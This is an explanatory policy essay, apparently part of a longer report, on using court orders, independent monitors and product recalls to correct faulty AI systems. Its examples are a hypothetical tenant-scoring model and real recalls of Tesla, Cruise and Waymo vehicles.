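| Population | Everyone the company scores who has an eviction case that didn't end in a judgment against them. Each person counts once, however many landlords they apply to. |
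| Input rule | The company must not give these cases to the model or use them in any other part of the score. |
| Main metric | The percentage of these people who would get a different recommendation from at least one landlord if the company removed the cases and reran the score. |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% over 12 months, and at most 2% at any landlord with more than 100 such applicants. |
| Check for substitutes | Their approval rate must be within 3 percentage points of the rate for similar applicants with no eviction case. |
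| Side limits | The approval rate for everyone else may fall by at most half a point. The company may not charge applicants for the change. |
| Data access | An independent reviewer receives the old and new models and the complete logs, chooses which court files to check, and may submit test applications without warning. |
| Deadline | 30 days for the input rule, 60 days for a first test on past applications, and 12 months for the first full set of results. |

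Under the old model, the main metric would be 75%, because the dismissed case changes the recommendation for 3,000 of the 4,000. The threshold allows 20 people a year to leave room for occasional errors in matching court records. The separate limit for large landlords prevents the company from concentrating those errors in one place.

The main metric can't detect a substitute for the dismissed case, such as a deduction for having moved often, because removing the case and rerunning the score wouldn't change that deduction. So the reviewer also has to compare people who have a dismissed case to people who don't but have the same income, rent and record of late payments. The order should list these characteristics, because if the company could choose them, it might include the number of previous addresses, which would hide the substitution.

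The order allows a 3-point gap because small differences can arise by chance. With 4,000 people in each group and an approval rate of about 75%, chance alone will often produce a gap of up to 2 points. With only a single quarter's 1,000 people in each group, the gap could be almost 4 points. A quarterly test with a 3-point limit would sometimes fail a sound model and sometimes pass a bad one, so the company should report every quarter but be judged on the annual figure.

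To check the side limit, the reviewer runs the old model on the same new applications. Comparing this year's approvals with last year's would be simpler, but a recession could lower the approval rate without any change to the model. A limit of half a percentage point would let the company reject another 480 of the 96,000 people who have no dismissed case. A judge might reasonably want a lower limit, or require a written explanation for any fall in their approval rate.

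The reviewer also needs the original court files because bad records can remove victims from the population. If the software misreads a dismissal as a judgment against the tenant, she is left out of the count of tenants with dismissed cases, and the mistake makes the company's results look better. Guidehouse found a similar problem at Meta, whose figures left out some impressions, such as those for users in unknown ZIP codes, but the omissions were too small to affect compliance. In the tenant case, the reviewer could check a random 500 files in which the software recorded a judgment and add any misread dismissals to the population.

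Meta had about 18 months from the settlement to reach its final targets, which may have been reasonable for a new system that had to work across a huge advertising platform. But the tenant-scoring company only has to stop counting some court records. Its engineers can do that in days or weeks, and each month of delay means another 250 wrongful rejections.

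## Supervising, revising and ending an order

Suppose the tenant-scoring company replaces its model every three months. It will release 20 versions during a five-year order, and its engineers, data suppliers and customers may all be different by the end. Someone has to keep checking the results, and someone has to decide when to stop. American judges have dealt with both problems since the 1950s, and most of the evidence on long orders comes from schools, prisons and police departments.

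### Should judges supervise organisations?

The law professor Abram Chayes gave the classic description of this work in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). In a traditional lawsuit, two parties argue about a past event, the judge decides who was right, and the case ends. In a case about segregated schools, the claimants are a large group whose members change every year. Much of the argument is about the future, and the remedy is a plan that the lawyers negotiate and the judge keeps revising. Chayes thought judges were fairly well suited to this because they are insulated from political pressure, can fit a plan to one institution, and have to answer complaints that a legislature could ignore.

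Owen Fiss went further in *The Forms of Justice* (1979), arguing that courts exist mainly to give practical meaning to public values such as equality. A large organisation can violate those values without anyone intending it, so the judge has to change how the organisation works. The tenant score fits this description, since no employee decided to reject 3,000 people a year. The rejections resulted from a data feed, a 25-point deduction and a threshold, which different people had chosen for different reasons.

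Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod, who had brought such cases themselves, became the best-known critics with *Democracy by Decree* (2003). They describe how a small group of lawyers, officials and court-appointed experts can end up running a public service for decades, mostly in private. Politicians don't always mind, because a decree can protect an agency's budget and give them someone else to blame. The Federalist quotes Schoenbrod as saying that democracy requires "key policies to be made by elected officials".

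The usual reply is that elected officials can safely ignore some people. Boylan and Mocan point out in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform* that prisoners can't vote and that most state judges face election every few years, whereas federal judges serve for life. Rejected tenants can vote, but most don't know a model scored them, so they are unlikely to organise.

The democratic objection is also much weaker when the order is against a private company, because nobody elected its managers. It applies fully when the order is against a city that uses a model to decide who receives benefits.

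### Agreements at other people's expense

The two sides of a lawsuit can sometimes agree most easily on terms that burden someone else. In Rockford, Illinois, a school board facing a desegregation suit accepted a consent decree that altered seniority rights the teachers' unions had negotiated and hadn't agreed to give up. Easterbrook (1992), writing for the federal appeals court, held that a consent decree is fundamentally a contract and gets its authority from the parties' agreement. The decree therefore couldn't override the teachers' contract unless the court found intentional discrimination.

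In *Evans v. City of Chicago*, a dispute about how Chicago paid court judgments against it, Judge Easterbrook wrote for the full court that a city need not obey a consent decree that serves no federal interest. Otherwise, officials could use a friendly settlement to adopt a policy that their successors could not repeal.

The tenant-scoring company could make a similar bargain. It might agree to have a person review every rejection and fund the reviews by charging each of its 100,000 yearly applicants $10. The claimants' lawyers would win a generous remedy and the company would pay nothing, while applicants with no connection to the case would pay $1 million a year. Managers can also shift costs to their successors. An executive who plans to leave in two years may readily accept an expensive duty that starts in year three. A judge who reviews a settlement should therefore ask who will bear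 each cost, and when, and give those people a chance to object.

Consent decrees let government lawyers finish cases quickly and spread limited resources, Goldfarb writes in the *New York University Law Review*, citing a count in which the Justice Department settled 81% of its antitrust cases by consent decree between 1955 and 1967. An agency that needs a quick settlement may accept terms it doesn't have the staff to enforce.

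### What monitoring costs and who pays

After the judgment, the company still knows more than the judge about which tests the next version will probably fail and how much better it could do. If the judge tightens the target whenever results improve, the company has a reason to improve slowly. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. A company that could reduce its error rate to 0.1% may prefer to report 0.4% if it expects 0.1% to become next year's limit. Fixing all the targets at the start avoids this, but the judge then has to choose them with less information.

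A *monitor*, an independent person or firm who checks compliance, can narrow the gap in knowledge but costs money. Suppose a monitor for the tenant score costs $400,000 a year. If the fault returns, it causes 250 wrongful rejections a month at $4,000 each. Without a monitor it would last a year before anyone noticed, and with one it would last three months. The monitor therefore prevents nine months of harm, or $9 million, whenever the fault comes back. Monitoring is worth its cost if

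(annual chance that the fault returns) × $9 million > $400,000

That means a chance above about 4.4% a year. The chance is probably higher than that just after the repair, when nobody knows whether the repair will survive the next version. After several years it may be lower, in which case the money would do more good elsewhere. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the monitor makes the company work more carefully, which would justify keeping the monitor longer.

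Monitors also have their own interests. A consulting firm that hopes to sell the company other services may be too lenient. A monitor whose fees stop when the order ends may keep finding new problems. Merrick Garland, President Biden's attorney general, tried to reduce the second risk in police cases by capping monitors' budgets and requiring a hearing after five years on whether to end the agreement, according to an Associated Press report reprinted by Crime in America. A sensible arrangement for an AI company would have the judge or agency choose the monitor and the company pay a fixed fee into a court account. The monitor should do no other work for the company during the order or for a few years afterwards.

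### Police departments

Since 1994, the US Justice Department has been able to investigate police departments for repeated violations of people's rights and sue for reforms. Researchers have studied these cases more than any other kind of long-running order. Powell, Meitl and Worrall counted civil rights lawsuits, and Goh (2020) counted deaths. Devi and Fryer (2020) looked at crime, as did Campbell's *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety* (2025) and Edwards and Rushin's *De-Policing* (2025).

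| Study | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, Meitl and Worrall | 23 departments with decrees between 1990 and 2013 | Risk of civil rights lawsuits lower by up to 36% | Lawsuits are an indirect measure of misconduct |
| Goh | Over 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, 36 with federal intervention | 29% fewer deaths under decrees with a court-appointed monitor, no significant change under decrees without one | Few departments had each type of intervention |
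| Devi and Fryer | Cities under investigation, with and without an earlier viral video or similar incident | Less crime where there was no viral incident, almost 900 extra homicides where there was one | Public outrage and the investigation came close together |
| Campbell | Seattle, during a 2011 investigation | 24% fewer police stops, no detectable rise in serious crime | One city, and the period before its decree |
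| Edwards and Rushin | Cities with federal intervention and a control group | No sign that police reduced enforcement, and lower crime some years later | Cities in the two groups may have differed in other ways |

Goh's comparison is the most relevant to the design of an order, because it suggests that a decree without a monitor may achieve very little. But deaths rose by 85% where the Justice Department only sent a letter of recommendations. Goh suggests that departments may have seen the letter as a slap on the wrist, which might explain why deaths didn't fall but hardly explains such a large rise. The sample is small and the 85% is implausible, so the 29% deserves some caution as well.

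The studies of crime disagree less than they seem to. Devi and Fryer blame the extra homicides on a sudden drop in police activity, which in Chicago fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation began. Campbell chose Seattle partly because there was little public outrage there. Officers still made fewer stops, but more than 90% of the reduction came from traffic and suspicious-activity stops, which may do little to prevent serious crime. Campbell's estimates rule out an increase in serious crime of more than 2% or 3%. So scrutiny can make people cut back on an activity, and the effect on the public depends on how useful that activity was. A scoring company under an order might similarly refuse to score anyone with a court record, and landlords might then reject those applicants without looking further.

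The reduction in lawsuits may also be temporary. According to a news report reprinted in Improving Police's *Federal Consent Decrees* (2017), it occurred mostly while the decree was in force, and the Crime and Justice Research Alliance says it may not last. Other effects could take much longer to appear, and a study that stops after five years would miss most of them. *The Impact of Affirmative Action Litigation on Police Killings of Civilians* (2024) found that the threat of lawsuits over police hiring reduced killings of non-white civilians in the long run, and that departments were still more diverse 25 years later.

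Chicago is the best example of an order that changed written policies faster than police conduct. *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working* (Lehman, 2023) reports that the city missed 37 of the first 50 deadlines in its 236-page decree of 2019. By June 2022 the city was in at least preliminary compliance with most paragraphs, which generally meant that it had adopted an acceptable policy, but the number of people killed by Chicago police had barely changed since 2019. Lehman, a fellow at the conservative Manhattan Institute, suggests that the department either resisted the decree or had already reformed. The second explanation is plausible because police killings had fallen steeply from about 2015, after protests over the police shooting of 17-year-old Laquan McDonald. If it is correct, a study starting in 2019 could miss improvements that the threat of a decree helped bring about.

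### Prisons and schools

Boylan and Mocan used data from 1951 to 2006 to study 12 states whose entire prison systems came under federal court orders because of crowding. Four years before the order, these states spent about 72% as much per prisoner as other states, after adjusting for income. The figure was 87% in the year of the order and 102% two years later. Deaths in prison fell. The number of prisoners per head of population also fell, which accounts for some of the rise in spending per prisoner.

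The states seem to have paid for this partly by cutting cash welfare, and they did not reverse either change when the orders ended. Education spending stayed the same. The welfare cuts strongly support Sandler and Schoenbrod's complaint, because the judges heard from prisoners but not from the welfare recipients who bore part of the cost.

In the early 1990s, three Supreme Court decisions made it easier for school districts to leave desegregation orders. Lutz's *Post Brown vs. the Board of Education* (2005) found that ending a court-ordered plan led to a gradual, moderate increase in segregation and to more Black students dropping out. A preliminary conference paper, *Educational Consequences of the End of Court-Ordered School Desegregation*, suggests that extra money for schools in poor, minority neighbourhoods offset some of the harm to Black students' achievement.

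One possible reason for the difference is that a prison system keeps the staff and buildings it gained under an order, while a school district redraws its attendance zones every few years. If that is right, AI companies are more like school districts, because each new version of a model could bring back the old fault, even if nobody wants it to.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Courts don't assign orders at random. The government usually investigates a police department after an unusually bad period, and such periods tend to end by themselves. Suppose a department kills ten people in an average year and 16 in a very bad one. The government then obtains a decree, and the next year the department kills ten again. The decree appears to have reduced deaths by more than a third, but it may have had no effect. Comparing the department with others that also had a bad year would help, but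 those departments may have avoided an order because they had already started to reform.

Ending desegregation orders can provide better evidence of their effects. The Hechinger Report's *Was Brown v. the Board a Failure* quotes the Stanford researcher Sean Reardon, who found that courts had released school districts that were about as segregated as those they kept under supervision. If release was close to arbitrary, a later difference between the two groups is more likely to be due to the release.

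The supervised organisation often supplies the data used to evaluate it. *Do Consent Decrees Reduce the Use of Force*, a conference paper, therefore compares police reports with hospital admissions. An evaluation of the tenant score could similarly check that data against court files and a survey of applicants.

For AI, a judge could get better evidence than any of these studies had. If the company has several hundred landlords as customers, the judge could have it install a repair for a random half of them a month before the rest. The delay would be short, and the difference between the two groups would be a fair estimate of the repair's effect.

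### Changing or ending a decree

For much of the 20th century, courts rarely released a company from a decree it had agreed to. In *United States v. Swift* (1932), the Supreme Court refused to release meatpacking companies from terms they had accepted 12 years earlier. It required a clear showing of "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions". Goldfarb notes that later courts applied this strict test broadly. Governments could get decrees changed more easily. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), the Court said that a judge could strengthen an antitrust decree that had failed to achieve its purpose.

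*Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) introduced a more flexible test for cases about public institutions, and many lower courts have since used it for companies too. Boston's sheriff had agreed to build a jail with one prisoner in each cell, but the number of prisoners grew and the sheriff wanted to put two in some of them. The Court set out two steps:

1. The party that wants a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. New facts can be enough if they make compliance much more burdensome, make the decree unworkable, or mean that enforcing it would harm the public.
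2. The new terms must be suitably tailored to the change.

A party usually can't get an order changed because of something it expected when it signed. The tenant-scoring company therefore couldn't escape its order by pointing to its new model, since everyone knew there would be one. If a state stopped publishing the outcomes of eviction cases, however, nobody could calculate the main metric. The company could then ask to replace that metric with, say, a monthly check of 500 paper files, but it couldn't ask to drop the rule against counting dismissed cases.

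*Frew v. Hawkins* (2004) concerned a decree about children's health care in Texas. State officials argued that a federal court couldn't enforce promises that went beyond what federal law required. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but said judges should promptly return control to the state once it had achieved the decree's purpose. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), a closely divided Court applied that idea to an order about funding for Arizona pupils who were learning English. The lower courts had looked mainly at whether the state had provided the money. The Court said they should also have asked whether the state now obeyed the law by other means, such as better teaching methods.

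Both decisions rest partly on respect for elected state governments, so courts may be less sympathetic to a company. The reasoning in *Horne* is still useful, though. If the tenant-scoring company stops using eviction records, it makes little sense to keep requiring quarterly reports on how it handles them.

Judges have less freedom to rewrite terms on their own initiative. According to Prison Legal News' *Second Circuit Discusses Consent Decrees*, a court can't replace a decree's terms with its own, even if its own would better serve the decree's goals. Anyone who expects the technology to change should therefore put a procedure for updating the tests into the decree.

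### Automatic limits

Congress set much stricter limits on court orders about prisons. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1995, an order must be narrowly drawn, go no further than necessary and use the least intrusive means of correcting the violation. According to an Oxford University Press summary of *Brown v. Plata*, orders to release prisoners must meet extra conditions, including that crowding is the main cause of the violation. In that case, the Supreme Court still upheld an order for California to remove tens of thousands of people from its overcrowded prisons.

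The Act also lets either side ask to terminate an order two years after a judge grants it, and again a year after each refusal. The judge must agree unless the order is still needed to correct a current and continuing violation. If the judge takes more than 30 days to decide, the order is normally suspended, though the judge can extend this period to 90 days for good cause.

A deadline like this stops an order from continuing merely because nobody has asked to end it. But checking only for a current violation works poorly for AI. If the tenant-scoring company obeys its order for two years, it has no current violation, so the order ends, and the next version can start counting dismissed cases again. It would be better to ask whether the company would still meet the target without the order. Nobody can be certain of that, but a judge can look at how the company prevents faulty versions from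 reaching customers.

### Facebook under supervision

The FTC put Facebook under a 20-year order in 2012, after accusing it of misleading users about who could see their information. Facebook had to stop making such misstatements, run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to report on it every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that the programme had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, was using data from Facebook users, and Facebook asked it to delete the data.

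The FTC opened a new investigation in March 2018, after further press reports. It alleged that Facebook had broken the order by, among other things, giving outside apps data that users' friends had chosen to restrict. The $5 billion penalty in 2019 was by far the largest the FTC had obtained for a privacy violation, and came to about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. The first seven years of supervision do not look like a success, although nobody knows what Facebook would have done without the order.

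The 2019 settlement imposed the penalty and also changed how Facebook was supervised. The assessor now had to do its own sampling and testing and couldn't rely mainly on what Facebook's managers said. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally and could be penalized individually for a false statement. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. This review requirement is the most useful one to copy for AI, because it applies automatically to products that didn't exist when the FTC wrote the order. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement left Facebook's business model, and so its reasons for collecting data, largely intact.

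In 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, partly because the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. Meta, formerly Facebook, challenged the agency's power to do this in court.

### Rytr and changes of government

The FTC used the same power in the opposite direction when it cancelled its order against Rytr, the AI writing tool company. It had approved the order on 16 December 2024 over the dissents of two commissioners, one of whom, Andrew Ferguson, then became chairman. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* dates the cancellation to 22 December 2025 and calls it the first result of the review of old orders that the White House requested.

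The FTC can reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies on the public interest and mentions no change in Rytr's conduct. It says that the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr's tool, only that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. It quotes Ferguson's dissent, which compared the tool to pencils and printers that somebody might use for a false advertisement. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so the FTC didn't have to wait the usual 30 days for a reply. No judge had to approve the cancellation.

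The cancellation may well have been right, since the dissenters had made the same legal objections before they controlled the agency. But it means a company can be under an order one December and free of it the next because different people run the agency, and a 20-year order will last through five presidential elections.

Police decrees have had a similar history. Attorney General Jeff Sessions restricted them on his last day in office in November 2018, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and Garland later brought them back with the new limits on monitors. In April 2025 President Trump gave the Justice Department 60 days to review every existing decree, according to Sahan Journal. The next month the department moved to drop its agreements with Minneapolis and Louisville. It argued that the earlier investigators had confused statistical disparities with intentional discrimination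 and that decrees were an expensive way to micromanage local police, The Marshall Project (2025) reports.

How well an order survives depends largely on who has the power to end it.

| Form of order | Who can end it early | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agency's own order | The agency, by a vote | Rytr |
| An agreement that no judge has approved | The government can ask the court to dismiss the case | Minneapolis and Louisville |
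| A decree entered by a judge | A judge, usually after one side shows that circumstances have changed | Seattle, whose 2012 decree was still in force in October 2024 |
| A decree that a different government enforces | A judge, usually at the request of that government or the defendant | Chicago, where Illinois brought the case and the first Trump administration opposed the decree |

Companies can respond to this uncertainty by waiting. If the tenant-scoring company must spend $3 million on a new system within three years, and there is an even chance that the next administration will cancel the order first, it has good reason to start as late as possible. The order should therefore schedule the expensive duties early. A second enforcer, such as a state attorney general or the claimants, also helps because it can go to court if the federal government stops enforcing the order.

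### A schedule for a model that keeps changing

The duties in the tenant-score order should cover any system the company sells that scores rental applicants or recommends whether to accept them, whatever its name, version or supplier. They should also bind anyone who buys the business. A few duties apply only to a particular version, such as withdrawing the faulty model by a set date and keeping a copy of it for comparison.

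The company then needs to know which changes require a new test.

| Event | What the company or monitor must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | The company reruns it on the past year's applicants who have a dismissed case, and sends the monitor the results and a copy of the model | Before release |
| New data supplier, or a new outside model that reads court documents | The monitor compares 500 results with the original court files | 30 days |
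| New recommended threshold | The company recalculates the main metric and everyone else's approval rate | Before the change |
| Successful complaints about dismissed cases double within a month | The company finds the cause and reports it | 14 days |
| A version exceeds the 0.5% limit after release | The company returns to the last version that passed | 24 hours |
| No change | The monitor carries out the full annual test | Every 12 months |

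The test before release takes little effort because a computer can rerun 4,000 applications in minutes. The company must not release a version that exceeds the 0.5% limit. The annual test is still necessary when the model stays the same, because landlords in a new state may send different applicants and courts may change how they record cases.

Deciding when to end the order is harder, because a clean record has to be very long before it shows that the company's process is safe and not just lucky. Suppose the company releases 12 versions in three years, and each has a 10% chance of bringing back the fault. There is still a 28% chance (0.9^12) that all 12 will pass.

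The monitor can learn more by testing the process directly. The monitor could prepare ten faulty versions in a copy of the company's release system without warning the engineers. One might count withdrawn cases, and another might deduct points for previous addresses. If the company's own checks stop all ten, that is a good reason to expect them to work after the monitor leaves. If they stop only six, three years of good results should not be enough to end the order.

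After three years, the judge could hold a hearing and end the monitoring if the company had met its annual targets and passed this test. Otherwise the order would continue to its fifth year and then expire, unless the judge found that the fault was likely to return. The burden of proof would be on the company to end the order early, and on the government or the claimants to extend it. The two sides could agree on legitimate changes to the tests through the monitor, and the judge would decide only if they disagreed.

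School segregation rose gradually after the orders ended, so we wouldn't learn much from the first few months without supervision. The company should therefore keep a copy of each version and publish the main metric every year for two years after the order expires. If the metric goes above 0.5% in those two years, the decree could let the judge restore the order without a new trial on whether the company broke the law.

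## Using recall powers to correct a product already in use

A court can't order the tenant-scoring company to change its model until a victim or a public agency sues. A product-safety regulator can act on a defect without a lawsuit, sometimes before anyone gets hurt. In a recall, the maker has to correct every unit, including those of customers who never complained, and pay for the work. Anyone the product has already injured has to claim compensation separately.

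The United States has had a recall law for unsafe cars since 1966, and self-driving cars fall under it. Their recalls are the best public record of what happens when a company offers a software update as the remedy for a dangerous AI system.

### From defect report to follow-up

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve car designs before sale. It relies on makers to report defects and investigates when it suspects they haven't.

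1. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. The report gives the number of vehicles, the defect and the planned remedy.
2. If the maker doesn't act, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, followed by a more thorough engineering analysis.
3. NHTSA can then request a recall and, if the maker refuses, order one. The maker can challenge the order in court.
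4. The maker tells the owners and repairs the vehicles free of charge, or replaces or refunds them. It reports every quarter on how many it has finished.
5. If the remedy doesn't seem to work, NHTSA can open a recall query, which may lead to a new or wider recall.

NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, without having to show that the maker was careless. Makers nearly always file a recall before NHTSA orders one. They call these recalls voluntary, but they have the same duty to provide a remedy as they would under an order.

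NHTSA began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after media reports that one of its cars had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, later listed 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were loading and unloading. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall, and Waymo then filed one.

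NHTSA can also decide that an update is enough without a recall. In April 2026 it ended an inquiry into a Tesla feature for moving a car remotely. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the incidents were infrequent and minor, and that Tesla had released several updates to improve obstacle detection. Closing an inquiry this way saves effort on small problems, but it leaves no recall remedy for NHTSA to audit if the problem returns.

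### Tesla's two million updates

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls the speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The recall followed eight weeks of meetings with the regulator, NHTSA, according to the agency's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). NHTSA had studied about 1,000 crashes and concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security. Tesla issued an update that made warnings more prominent and added checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

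According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), Tesla had updated 2,002,587 of 2,031,220 cars (98.6%) by the middle of 2025. Few recalls that require a garage visit come close to that rate. But the rate measures only installations, and drivers of updated cars can still be inattentive.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. When the agency tested the cars with the camera obscured, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

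The camera test is better evidence than the crashes. Twenty crashes among two million cars could mean that the update failed, or that it prevented many others. To tell which, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update, and how many of those trips ended in a similar crash. The camera test compares both versions under the same conditions, though it covers only one way for a driver to defeat the system.

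### Cruise and a very rare fault

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, filed two recalls in 2023. The first covered 300 vehicles, after one of them misjudged the movement of an articulated bus and rear-ended it. The second, in November, covered 950 vehicles and followed a much worse crash.

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The remedy was an update that would keep the car still after a crash like this.

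Cruise estimated that without the update a similar crash might cause a serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving a million miles a month, that would mean one such crash every ten months to eight years, so even a year without a repeat would be weak evidence that the update worked. Cruise never completed a year of driverless service with the update, because California had suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. For a fault this rare, a regulator has to rely on simulations and staged tests, preferably including some scenarios that the company hasn't seen.

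The case also showed how much the procedure depends on honest reports. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can update all of them without persuading other owners. It has often needed to do so. The table draws partly on the company's filings with NHTSA, including *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

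| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup truck on tow | Software | No later recall in this table concerned towed vehicles |
| June 2024 | 672 | Could hit utility poles and similar objects | Software and maps | The next recall also concerned fixed objects |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit chains and gates | Software first released in November 2024 | NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 |
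| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Software | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater on faster roads | Temporary limits on where and when the cars drive | NHTSA told Waymo to file a description of the missing remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software | Eleven closed-lane incidents from October to early November |
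| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a final remedy is ready | Waymo is still working on the remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Didn't always stay stopped for police hand signals | Software | Too early to tell |

Waymo had programmed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. After that update, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

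Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November and filed the recall 23 days later. The recall therefore didn't cause this repair, although NHTSA's investigation may have sped it up. The recall mainly provided a public description of the defect and the remedy, which NHTSA could use to judge later events.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. That timing doesn't prove the update failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the following year contained perhaps 36 weeks of school. If, for example, there were 15 incidents before completion and 25 after it, the weekly number would have fallen from 1.7 to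 0.7.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The same blog quotes Waymo saying it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to report the car. The most useful number would be illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. Waymo could probably calculate this, because its cars record their surroundings.

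Some of the later incidents may also have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update stopped the software from prioritising the bus's progress over keeping the car stopped, but it couldn't correct a wrong answer from a person.

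*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo's filing for its June recall, describes six events in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. The cars either failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways nine days later.

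Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed lanes. On 6 November the company updated the software so that the cars would encounter fewer such lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

The new incidents show that the June software hadn't solved the problem. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, when the fleet was about a sixth larger. These counts suggest the software achieved little, but Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the filings don't include how many freeway miles the cars drove.

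California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, without waiting for better statistics and despite the company's earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed the two November recalls described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

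A ban on freeway driving is crude, but it is easy to check, and it works even if nobody understands the fault. It also costs the company money while it lasts, which gives the company a reason to find a proper repair. A regulator could lift it in stages, for example by first allowing 50 cars back on the freeways with a person at the wheel.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-enabled medical devices before sale, and makers can recall them afterwards. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, or about 6%.

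Roughly 60% of the recalls concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements, and about a quarter concerned devices that stopped working or responded late. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market without tests on patients, so better testing could plausibly have caught some of the faults. The study can't establish how many, because faults are more likely to be noticed in devices that doctors use heavily. The AI was not always the cause, since some recalls involved physical or chemical hazards.

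A maker that wants to repair its model may also need a new FDA review, because a significant change to a medical device normally requires one. Hospitals can be left with the faulty version in the meantime. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what could go wrong.

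Suppose a model that looks for tumours performs badly on images from a new brand of scanner. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on those images, as long as the new version still finds at least 92% of tumours and raises false alarms on at most 10% of healthy scans. If the new version meets both requirements, the maker can install it without asking the FDA again, but if it finds only 90% of tumours, the plan doesn't permit the change. The maker may still have to report the correction as a recall if the old version endangered patients.

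Such a plan does for a medical device what the schedule of tests did for the tenant score. But it works only for problems that somebody foresaw. If the problem is that doctors trust the model too much, permission to retrain it on more scans doesn't help.

### Corrective powers in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies the methods of European product-safety law to "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

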